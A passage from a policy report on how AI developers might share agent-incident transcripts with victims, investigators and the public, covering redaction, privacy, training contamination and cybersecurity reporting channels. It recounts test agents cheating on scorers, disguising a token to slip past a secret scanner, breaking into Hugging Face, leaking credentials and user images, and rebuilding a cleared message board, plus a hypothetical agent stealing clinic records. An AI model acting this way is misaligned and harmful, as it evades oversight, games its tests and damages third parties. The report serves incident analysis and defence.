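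Distillation can work with little text. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and it outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. They carefully selected the 1,000 from a pool of 59,000. Training on the whole pool helped little more, but training on a random 1,000 gave clearly worse results. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples when it trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model in 2025. Neither experiment used records of agents working for days, so it is uncertain how well these numbers apply to transcripts.

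If a reasoning example is 5,000 tokens long, 1,000 examples total 5 million. Many of the July transcripts were about that long or longer, although much of their length is probably tool output. Publishing all 1,300 transcripts could therefore give a rival a useful amount of raw reasoning, but the rival may not want to train on agents that spent much of their time cheating.

The same numbers make OpenAI's limit on quotations harder to justify. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property ("for IP reasons"). A hundred passages of a few sentences each are almost useless for distillation. They might reveal something about training, but then OpenAI would probably have objected to particular passages, not to the total. A fixed number may have been quicker to agree on.

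METR chose which thirty to keep and paraphrased many of the others. It put paraphrases in curly brackets and used angle brackets inside them where it was unsure what the agent had meant. This is a careful system, but the paraphrases still lose information:

- METR appears to paraphrase one passage twice. In one version, other agents will get some evidence "if their <periodic check> sees it". In the other, they get it "through their automated check", and the doubt about whether the check will work has disappeared.
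- One agent learned to intercept commands and thought this might help it pass. METR's paraphrase suggests that it planned to redirect its own submission, but a footnote says it may have hoped to intercept commands from the scoring system. Tampering with the scoring system is arguably more serious, and readers can't judge which the agent intended without its words.
- METR left out a passage about whether faked commands could get past the scoring program. It was not one of the thirty, and METR was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it without giving "a false sense of precision".
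- The raw reasoning is clipped, as in "Sacrifice rational", while the paraphrases are mostly fluent English. A researcher who wants to know how readable agents' reasoning is can't learn much from them.

Trade secrets are a good reason not to publish raw reasoning in bulk or send it to a competitor. The restriction on sending it to competitors could have mattered in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where OpenAI's model used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The institute could explain the event to each company by sharing the other model's tool calls without its reasoning. Trade secrets are a much weaker reason to withhold reasoning from investigators who promise confidentiality, since METR read all the transcripts at OpenAI's offices with the reasoning intact.

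### Credentials, flaws and names

Anyone who reads a working password or access key can misuse it right away. On 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and immediately posted them to the message board. Another AI may also misuse a credential it reads. Axios reports that in a separate test at OpenAI, a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

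The owner can usually cancel a credential quickly, and after that the text is harmless. The risk therefore justifies warning the owner before sharing a transcript, but not withholding the transcript permanently. Finding every credential is harder. Companies use scanners that look for text shaped like a password or key. METR quotes an agent that noticed such a scanner rejecting its file and decided to disguise the token inside it. A developer that cleaned its transcripts with a similar scanner could easily miss the disguised copy. Nobody can properly clean the message-board files that METR couldn't decode, so they should stay out of any public release.

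Software flaws remain dangerous for longer, because the maker has to write a fix and every user has to install it. ExploitGym's targets are existing programs, and METR saw some agents develop working attacks to help others with their tasks. Releasing the full transcripts could therefore expose users of many programs unrelated to Hugging Face. Fixes presumably exist for most of the flaws, but people who haven't updated their software would still be at risk.

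A developer can also be wrong about whether it has closed a security hole. While responding to the outage in early July, OpenAI blocked a known way for agents to gain extra rights on the package service, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. By 13 July agents had administrator credentials for it again. Anyone preparing transcripts for release should first have the software's maker test the fix, and should check the transcripts for other ways to gain such rights.

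A transcript can also give away the names of third parties. METR omitted the names of services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident. Naming a company before it has repaired its systems could attract other attackers, although this rests mostly on common sense. But the company's customers may need the name to protect themselves. In one paraphrased passage of METR's report, an agent decides that it is free to find out what some cloud credentials can reach, and METR replaced the company's name with "[redacted cloud compute service]". Customers of that service can't tell from the report that they should check their accounts.

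These risks rule out publishing a transcript immediately, but not sharing it with people who can repair the damage. An affected party can safely receive its own credentials, and a software maker needs the full details of a flaw in its product. Investigators can usually work with a transcript in which labels replace the passwords.

### Personal data

A transcript can contain whatever the agent opened, including parts of a customer database. In July, agents obtained several private database records at Hugging Face and shared them on their message board, which created a second copy of the data.

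Users' data can also reach agents through training. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The images were behind unlisted links, which generally work for anyone who has the address. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, the users' settings had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and most of the data that agents sent to outside services did not come from users.

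OpenAI had de-identified the images. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* describes this as a process that is supposed to remove names, contact information and metadata. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people. If they did, removing the metadata would not have hidden any faces. Reuters' sources also said that personal details may not always be completely removed before an agent encounters the data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem*.

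De-identification was a reasonable precaution when OpenAI prepared the data for training, but after the leak it also prevented the company from warning the users whose pictures were involved. OpenAI said its technical approach and privacy policy stopped it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had provided them.

A transcript of one of these runs would have been unsafe to publish even with the names removed. It would probably have contained links to the uploaded images, and a reader could have opened the ones that still seemed to be online in late September. Investigators don't normally need to see such images or the real names in a database, so a developer can replace them with codes. An affected party may need the names to warn its own customers, but it doesn't need data that the agent took from anyone else.

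### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI for training on their work. Their case has led to the sharing of far more user records than any AI incident has, although the records are ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that the news organisations first requested 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

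Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November. OpenAI replied in a letter (quoted in Willison, 2025) that anyone suing an AI company could now demand tens of millions of conversations "without first narrowing for relevance". Wang refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but considered it adequately protected. The plaintiffs would receive a small share of the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify the logs it handed over, and a protective order governed the evidence in the case. (Lee also gives the sample as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would mean a total of only 4 billion.) The court wanted the whole sample because even conversations without the plaintiffs' articles could help show whether ChatGPT competes with their work. METR had a similar problem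 with the first transcripts OpenAI selected for it.

On 15 January Wang called the amount OpenAI had removed during de-identification "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo the work quickly with a lighter touch (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). Removing too much protects the company from complaints by its users but deprives the recipient of evidence. An investigator who can't appeal to a judge might have to accept that loss.

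In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). The news organisations asked for sanctions in July. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content (Moreno's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* (2026)). In August OpenAI denied violating a preservation order or misrepresenting what it could search. By 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can settle a case without a trial (Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)).

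The case is good evidence that a court can make a company share sensitive records in bulk with recipients under the court's control. It doesn't support publishing them. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objects that nobody asked or notified the users, and doubts that anonymisation solves the problem. That objection would be stronger for incident transcripts. Stein distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. People whose records an agent stole did not give them to OpenAI, so a court that followed his reasoning might well require stricter terms for their data.

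### Teaching later models the same behaviour

Developers train models on text from the internet, so published transcripts could become training data. A later model might then learn the agents' methods, or learn that AI agents usually cheat and break into other companies. This would harm anyone who uses the later model, even if its developer had nothing to do with the original incident.

Some experiments suggest this can happen. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to get a high score. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but the models became more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. Standard further training removed the most severe behaviour, though subtler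 effects might persist.

Anthropic also encountered the problem by accident. Its system card for Claude 4 (2025) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to a fictional company from one of Anthropic's safety experiments. Public transcripts of that experiment had entered the training data. This is the closest precedent for published incident transcripts, but Anthropic noticed and dealt with the problem before release. Neither case involved records of a real break-in, so it is unknown how large an effect such records would have.

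Agents can also use a published transcript without being trained on it, if they find it. METR traces the search for Hugging Face credentials to an agent that had found a restricted dataset there of transcripts of another model taking a similar hacking test. That agent asked the others whether anyone had credentials. METR's AI tools later analysed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and marked 89 as interested in task solutions or in transcripts from private datasets. METR had no time to check these classifications closely, but the agents quite clearly valued other agents' transcripts.

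Publishers can reduce the training risk by adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find a document and leave it out of their training data. This works only if developers check for the string and people who copy the document keep it in. The string doesn't stop an agent from looking the transcript up during a test, so developers should stop using a test before they publish transcripts of it. These concerns apply mainly to open publication, since letting a few investigators read transcripts in an office doesn't put them on the internet. The public also already has large collections of the July agents' code and messages.

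### One transcript, three recipients

Suppose that, in an internal test, a developer asks an agent to repair a booking program. The agent finds an access key to a real clinic's system and downloads the clinic's appointments. The table shows how the developer might redact the transcript after warning the clinic. The developer could label each version to show who may pass it on.

| Line | Full transcript | Clinic | Investigator | Public |
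|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: repair the program, using only the test server | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | Reasoning: no sample data here; 31 hours of budget left, so look elsewhere | Removed | Kept | "The agent had no sample data and looked elsewhere" |
| 3 | Tool call, 14:02: found key K-7731 to the clinic's system on a public site | Kept | Kept, with "Key A" for the key | "Found an access key to a health service" |
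| 4 | Reasoning: real clinic, not part of the test; scorer only checks that the program runs | Removed | Kept | "The agent recognised that the clinic was real and continued" |
| 5 | Tool call, 14:05: used an unfixed flaw in the clinic's software to get past a download limit | Warning about the flaw and a temporary workaround | Kept, without the working command | Removed until users have a fix |
| 6 | Reply: 212 appointments, starting with Ana Ruiz, physiotherapy, 4 May | Kept | Kept, with codes for names | "Received 212 appointments" |
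| 7 | Tool call, 14:09: copied the file to a sharing site at a stated address | Kept | Kept, with "Site B" for the address | "Copied the file to an outside site" |
| 8 | Reasoning: leave the copy there, since later runs may need sample data | Removed | Kept | "The agent left the copy online" |

The clinic can cancel the key, match the times to its own logs, ask the sharing site to delete the file and warn its patients. It doesn't know why the agent wanted the data. More seriously, it doesn't know that later runs may have downloaded the copy, because that possibility appears only in line 8, which the developer removed because it was reasoning. The developer can, in its own words, describe the risk to the clinic.

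The investigator can establish that the agent had correctly identified the clinic as real, and that its expectations about the scoring program gave it little reason to stop. They can also search other transcripts for "Key A" and "Site B" to find any later run that used the key or the copy, but only if the developer uses the same labels in every transcript. The investigator would have to ask the clinic whether the appointments were genuine, so the developer should provide a way to contact it.

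Members of the public can learn that the agent knowingly entered a health service's system and roughly how much it took. They can't check whether the developer warned the clinic, because they don't know which clinic it was. They also can't tell that the scoring program may have contributed, because the paraphrase of line 4 includes what the agent recognised but not why it continued. The developer could add that reason without exposing the clinic, the patients or anything useful to a rival, though it might embarrass whoever designed the test.

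## How cybersecurity passes incident evidence between organisations

Security teams have sent sensitive evidence to selected outsiders for decades, through sharing centres and with handling labels, standard file formats and legal deadlines. These channels work quite well for evidence that identifies an intruder or a software flaw, but much less well for evidence of why an agent did something. As far as their public statements show, none of them, including those created for AI, has passed on a transcript.

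### Sharing centres and handling labels

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership body through which organisations in one industry warn each other about attacks. American industries began to set them up after a presidential directive in 1998, and banks, hospitals and technology companies now have their own. A member that finds an intruder tells the centre what it saw. Analysts there compare the report with others and warn the other members, often without naming the one that reported the intruder. A bank has good reason to warn its competitors, because the same attacker may already be inside their systems and they may later warn the bank about another attack.

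An AI developer would be less comfortable sharing transcripts through an information-sharing centre, because they are evidence about its own model and precautions, and its rivals would be among the members keenest to read them. The centre could keep the transcripts from rivals by having its own analysts read them and sending members only the lessons, but the developer would still be reporting on itself.

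Members mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. The version from 2022 has five:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows the organisation to tell clients who need to know.
- TLP:GREEN is for the recipient's wider community, but not for public channels.
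- TLP:CLEAR is for anyone.

Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels would suit the clinic whose appointments an agent downloaded. The developer could mark the clinic's version of the transcript TLP:AMBER, so that the clinic could warn its patients, and the investigator's version TLP:RED. But a label only limits who the information may be shared with, not how long a recipient may keep a transcript or whether they may paste it into a commercial AI tool or train a model on it. Labels also have no legal force by themselves, so a developer worried about these uses or about retention would need a contract as well.

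### Indicators that machines can read

STIX is a standard machine-readable format for describing attacks, and TAXII is a standard way of sending those descriptions between servers. OASIS, a standards body, approved the current versions in 2021.

Suppose the people who run the Python library want to warn others about the malicious package that Claude published during one of Irregular's tests. They would write a STIX indicator with a pattern to search for (a file with a given fingerprint), the date from which the pattern is valid, a short description and a Traffic Light label. A subscriber's computer would collect the indicator from a TAXII server, and security software would search the subscriber's machines for the file. This can take minutes and doesn't require anyone to read a report first.

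Besides files and addresses, STIX has standard fields for a running program and its command line, for network traffic and for user accounts, and it can link them to one another. An investigator could therefore express many of an agent's tool calls in STIX. However, STIX has no standard field for the agent's instructions or reasoning, and its entry for an incident is a stub with room for little more than a name and a description. An investigator could attach the reasoning as a free-text note, but the recipient's software could only display it.

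### Disclosing software flaws

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the details become public afterwards. A deadline stops the maker from delaying indefinitely. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and if the maker meets that deadline, users get 30 days to install the fix before the details become public. Each published flaw usually gets a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

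Some of the July evidence went through this system. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) links to JFrog release notes that list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. JFrog makes the package service that OpenAI uses. The agents may not have used all eight vulnerabilities. Other companies that run the same software could install the fixes without knowing anything about the agents.

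The US government has since expanded this channel for AI. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House announced in July 2026 that it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on flaws. Its Gold Eagle clearinghouse checks flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and helps coordinate fixes. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse discloses these flaws through the platform already used by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cybersecurity agency.

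An agent's behaviour doesn't fit this process. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it shouldn't have had, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws, with fields borrowed from software security to make the flaws easier to reproduce and sort. This would work well for a prompt that reliably makes a model misbehave, but less well for something like the July attack, in which many agents influenced one another over several days, because nobody could repeat the sequence.

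The existing channel for security reports is also crowded. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Volunteers are already struggling to fix code, so they shouldn't have to read transcripts as well.

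The deadline is worth copying, though. Developers often have a good reason to withhold part of a transcript, such as an unfixed flaw, but that reason eventually expires. A rule could require them to release the withheld lines to investigators or the public a fixed number of days after fixing the flaw, unless they gave a new reason. None of OpenAI's redactions from METR's report had a published expiry date.

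### Reporting to authorities in stages

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. After a significant incident, an organisation must send the national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The warning states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The notification adds a first assessment of the damage and any available indicators of compromise. A final report, due a month after the notification, must describe the incident in detail and give its likely root cause.

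Reporting in stages is sensible because victims learn what happened gradually, but the July case shows that the final report can fall due before the victim knows why it was attacked. If NIS2 covered Hugging Face and the deadlines ran from 13 July, the early warning would have been due on 14 July and the notification on 16 July. Hugging Face could have met both, since it published a disclosure on 16 July. Its final report would have been due on 16 August, ten days before OpenAI and METR published theirs. Hugging Face could have explained how the agents got in, but it would have had to rely on its own guess and whatever OpenAI had told it privately to explain why they did so.

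The American equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which was not yet in force in November 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Organisations would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, and send updates when they learned more. CISA estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

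CIRCIA has stronger evidence rules than California's AI law. Under the draft rule, an organisation would have to keep its records of a reported incident for two years, and CISA would have subpoena power (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026). The records listed in the draft include relevant log entries and forensic artefacts, which should cover an agent's transcript if the reporting organisation has one.

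Both laws mainly require the organisation whose own systems were harmed to report, so a company whose AI agents attack another organisation often won't have to. OpenAI might have had to report its agents' attack on OpenAI, if either law covered it, but the report on the Hugging Face intrusion would have come from Hugging Face. On 9 November, CISA introduced a voluntary form that asks for the attacker's methods to be described using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. This will help CISA notice when the same agents have attacked several organisations, but victims still can't report the agents' reasoning because they haven't seen it.

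### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents and publish its findings. The board, whose members came from government and private companies, could combine a victim's records with a provider's, but it had no subpoena power.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's most relevant inquiry examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the board obtained data from and interviewed 20 organisations and experts, and that Microsoft cooperated fully. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

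The inquiry led Microsoft to correct its public account. The company had written in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a fault. It later told the board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. So outsiders can be useful even without legal powers, if they can keep asking questions. They can't recover missing records, however, and the board finished its work without learning how the hackers had got the key.

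The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a more detailed type of log, which many of Microsoft's other customers didn't have. A business that runs an agent and receives only a summary of its reasoning is in a similar position to those customers, except that it usually can't buy the full reasoning.

In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. A new board could probably have handled the July incident, because Microsoft and OpenAI both cooperated with outside reviewers. But a government that can dismiss the members during an inquiry has a good deal of control over what the public learns.

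### How well the sharing works

The best official evidence on indicator sharing comes from audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service that has distributed indicators in STIX format since 2016. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. This was partly because an important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. A 2022 audit found that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

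*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) found similar gaps in commercial services when it compared the indicators sold by two leading vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When both listed the same indicator, one vendor was on average a month behind the other. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, because the vendors may see different attacks, but a customer who buys only one feed probably misses most of what is known. A month's delay is also far too long for an intrusion like July's, which lasted about three days inside Hugging Face.

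*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer group of over 4,000 members that shared malicious web domains during the pandemic. Existing detection services had already identified 58.4% of the domains on the group's blocklist when it listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. More of the group's listings were new when they concerned its own subject, which is some reason to think that a group devoted to AI agents would find things that general services miss.

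A sharing scheme among AI developers would also be fragile, because a handful of them hold most of the transcripts from the most capable models. If one stopped contributing, the others couldn't replace its evidence. Missing context is an even bigger problem for AI incidents than for other cybersecurity incidents. An address shared without an explanation is still worth blocking, but a line of an agent's reasoning is nearly useless without the instructions and replies that came before it.

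### Sharing bodies for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's June testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). The companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories: flaws that could compromise a model, threats from people trying to misuse or break into one, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Progress Update* includes hacking ability and model autonomy in the last category, so the July attack would fit there. The companies have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols.

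Of these, a collection of jailbreaks is the most like a set of transcripts, because it contains text that people gave to models and may include the replies. But it shows how someone attacked a model rather than what a model did to someone else. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that the agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members must share anything after an incident. Affected parties such as Hugging Face aren't members.

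There are three other AI schemes, one of which is still only a plan:

- MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024. Contributors submit accounts of incidents and receive anonymised data about other people's. Anonymising a short account is easy enough, but a full transcript is likely to identify the developer, the victim or both.
- CISA's AI collaboration playbook, which CISA (2025) describes as voluntary, tells companies how to share information about AI incidents and flaws, what protections apply and what the agency will do with it. It is a procedure for sharing, so it doesn't create a new format or archive.
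- The White House ordered an AI information sharing and analysis centre in July 2025. In February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that already exist. The IT-ISAC is one of them, but it has a point, since an AI agent can attack a hospital as easily as a software company.

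The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that comes closest to sharing transcripts. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip company Nvidia created in July and the Linux Foundation now runs, published a draft of it for comment on 4 August, which Hugging Face helped write. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any AI system that enters a third party's systems without authorisation, even if it believed it was in a simulation. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary report within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for warning customers of a credible data exposure.

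OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Counting from that date, the confidential report would have been due on 24 July and the public one on 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its own. SAFE's definition would also cover Claude's break-ins during Irregular's tests, which California's definition of deception probably does not cover.

The draft would require members to preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Members could preserve a transcript without sharing it, but Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that he wanted cybersecurity experts to get access to such "flight recorders" after accidents. He and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model. That system collects written reports, mostly from pilots and other aviation staff.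 The National Transportation Safety Board reads flight recorders after a crash and has legal power to obtain them. A confidential exchange based on NASA's system would therefore gather many useful reports of near misses, but it might never receive the recordings.

SAFE also lacks most of the leading AI developers. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found in October that the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Asked about OpenAI, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that several large companies had not signed up and that hundreds of others were waiting for approval. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the alliance. Most of the leading developers are therefore in the Forum, which leaves out the victims, and haven't joined the alliance, which includes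 Hugging Face. An early September copy of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

### Sorting the Hugging Face evidence

By 16 July Hugging Face had used AI to extract indicators of compromise from its logs, but its public disclosure that day listed none. It could fairly easily have sent them to a sharing centre in STIX format, but they would have gone out of date quickly, because the agents worked from short-lived sandboxes that might be gone before anyone received the warning. The agents also controlled their programs through public services, and blocking the address of a public service can cut off its ordinary users.

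| Evidence from July | Existing channel | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the agents used | STIX indicator | Whether the address belonged to the agents, a public service or another victim, unless the sender adds it |
| Fingerprints of attack files | STIX indicator | Any copy that the agents encoded differently, because its fingerprint changes |
| Stolen credentials | Private notice to the owner | Little, if the owner acts at once |
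| Flaws in the package service | Coordinated disclosure, with CVE numbers | How the agents found them |
| Techniques, such as using a stolen account | ATT&CK terms in a report to CISA or a sharing centre | Failed attempts and the order of events, unless someone writes them out |
| OpenAI's instructions to the agents | Free text only | Whether the agents broke a rule or never received one |
| Chain of thought | Free text only | Why the agents carried on, and what they thought the scoring program would check |
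| Message board and division of work | Partly, as files and linked accounts | Which agent persuaded which, and what each of them knew |

The evidence in the first five rows can help another organisation find or stop the agents, while the remaining three rows matter most for preventing the next attack. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives an example of why the first kind isn't enough. By 6 July, OpenAI had cleared the agents' message board and fixed the flaw they had been exploiting. Two days later, the agents had rebuilt the board by a completely different method. An indicator for the first board would have missed the second. A warning that agents from this test were looking for ways to talk to each other would still have been useful, but there is no standard indicator for it.

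Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) suggests that the first clue may be a program reading secrets or contacting services that it has no reason to touch. Defenders can share detection rules for that behaviour through the existing channels. The rules don't depend on a particular address or reveal anything a developer would want to hide. But they detect the behaviour without explaining it, so they don't help researchers work out which part of the training or the test to change.

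### What a new format would need

The main difficulty in moving transcripts between organisations is keeping their meaning and restrictions attached to the text. Size isn't an obstacle. If METR's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, at about four characters per token, the whole set would be roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A usable format would have to link each instruction, piece of reasoning, tool call and reply in order, and identify the exact model and scaffold. It would need consistent labels, so that "Key A" means the same thing in every company's file. It should also record each removal, who made it and why, so that recipients can tell whether a gap in the record means that nothing happened or that something was deleted.

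The best starting point is probably OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies already use to record what their software does. It breaks a job into steps, each with a start time, an end time and a link to the step that started it. Its conventions for generative AI add fields for the model, the agent, the tool calls, and the input and output text. These conventions were still in development in 2025, and the recommended default is not to record the text, because it can be sensitive and very long. A company that follows the standard could therefore have no transcript after an incident.

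| Need | Closest open standard | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and replies in order | OpenTelemetry | The text itself, unless the operator has switched on recording |
| Raw chain of thought | OpenTelemetry can store it as model output | Access, where the provider returns only a summary |
| Contact between agents | OpenTelemetry, when the software itself hands work from one agent to another | Contact that the developer did not plan, such as July's message board |
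| Restrictions on single lines | STIX, which can attach a Traffic Light label to part of an entry | A standard way to record what someone removed and why |
| Gaps in the record | OpenTelemetry can count some items that its own software dropped | Activity wiped by a reset, and times that someone estimated |
| Proof of origin | TRACE | Proof that what the agent recorded was true |

The Linux Foundation (2026) took over the TRACE specification in August, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft. TRACE uses hardware to authenticate records of what an agent's software did while running. This would help a recipient who doesn't trust the developer, though an authenticated record can still contain a false reply.

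Uber has released the main parts of a system that connects these pieces by reconstructing the chain from prompt to reasoning, tool call and result, according to ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026). The system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 machines, so recording agents in this detail is practical for a large company. But Uber runs all those machines itself, whereas in July the chain ran through OpenAI, Modal and Hugging Face. Redwood Research describes the agents as meant to be isolated from each other, so no software was passing a common identifier between them.

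Organisations could start sharing before anyone finishes such a standard. STIX lets users define extensions, so a developer could publish an entry for each agent run involved in an incident, with the model, the dates, the affected services, a fingerprint of the full transcript and a contact for requests. The developer would keep the transcript, but affected parties would know that it existed and which runs to ask about. If they later received the transcript, they could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same file. Hugging Face had none of this information in July when it was trying to work out whose agent was in its systems.

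## Whether protection from blame and lawsuits increases sharing

A standard format would make transcripts easier to send, but developers would still need a reason to send them. A passage in which an agent recognises that it has left its task can help other companies design better tests, but a lawyer for the organisation the agent attacked can also quote it as evidence that the developer's precautions were poor. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings externally, and fear of lawsuits is probably part of the reason.

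The usual remedy is to promise that whoever hands over evidence won't suffer for it. The promise may cover only the act of sharing, or also the use of the evidence in court, a regulator's penalties or even liability for the incident itself.

Protection may also fail to increase sharing when an incident is likely to stay secret. Suppose a developer finds a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed, and expects disclosure to cost $10 million in claims and legal fees. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the story comes out anyway, in which case the concealment raises the cost to $40 million. Silence therefore has an expected cost of $4 million, which is still less than the $5 million that disclosure would cost under a law that halved it. If the chance of exposure rises to 30%, the expected cost of silence is $12 million, and disclosure is cheaper even without protection.

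Sharing can also help a developer in court. Losey thinks the openness of OpenAI and Hugging Face may become one of their strongest defences, and that good records can disprove exaggerated claims. But he warns that a company's response to one incident can become evidence in the next. At the Black Hat conference, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said the company was slowing research so that security could catch up, and was also hardening its systems and monitoring agents much more closely. If its agents escape again, a plaintiff will ask whether OpenAI did those things.

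Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. Many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation behind the repairs, so a company's written account of what caused the fault has less protection than the repairs themselves.

### Discovery, privilege and waiver

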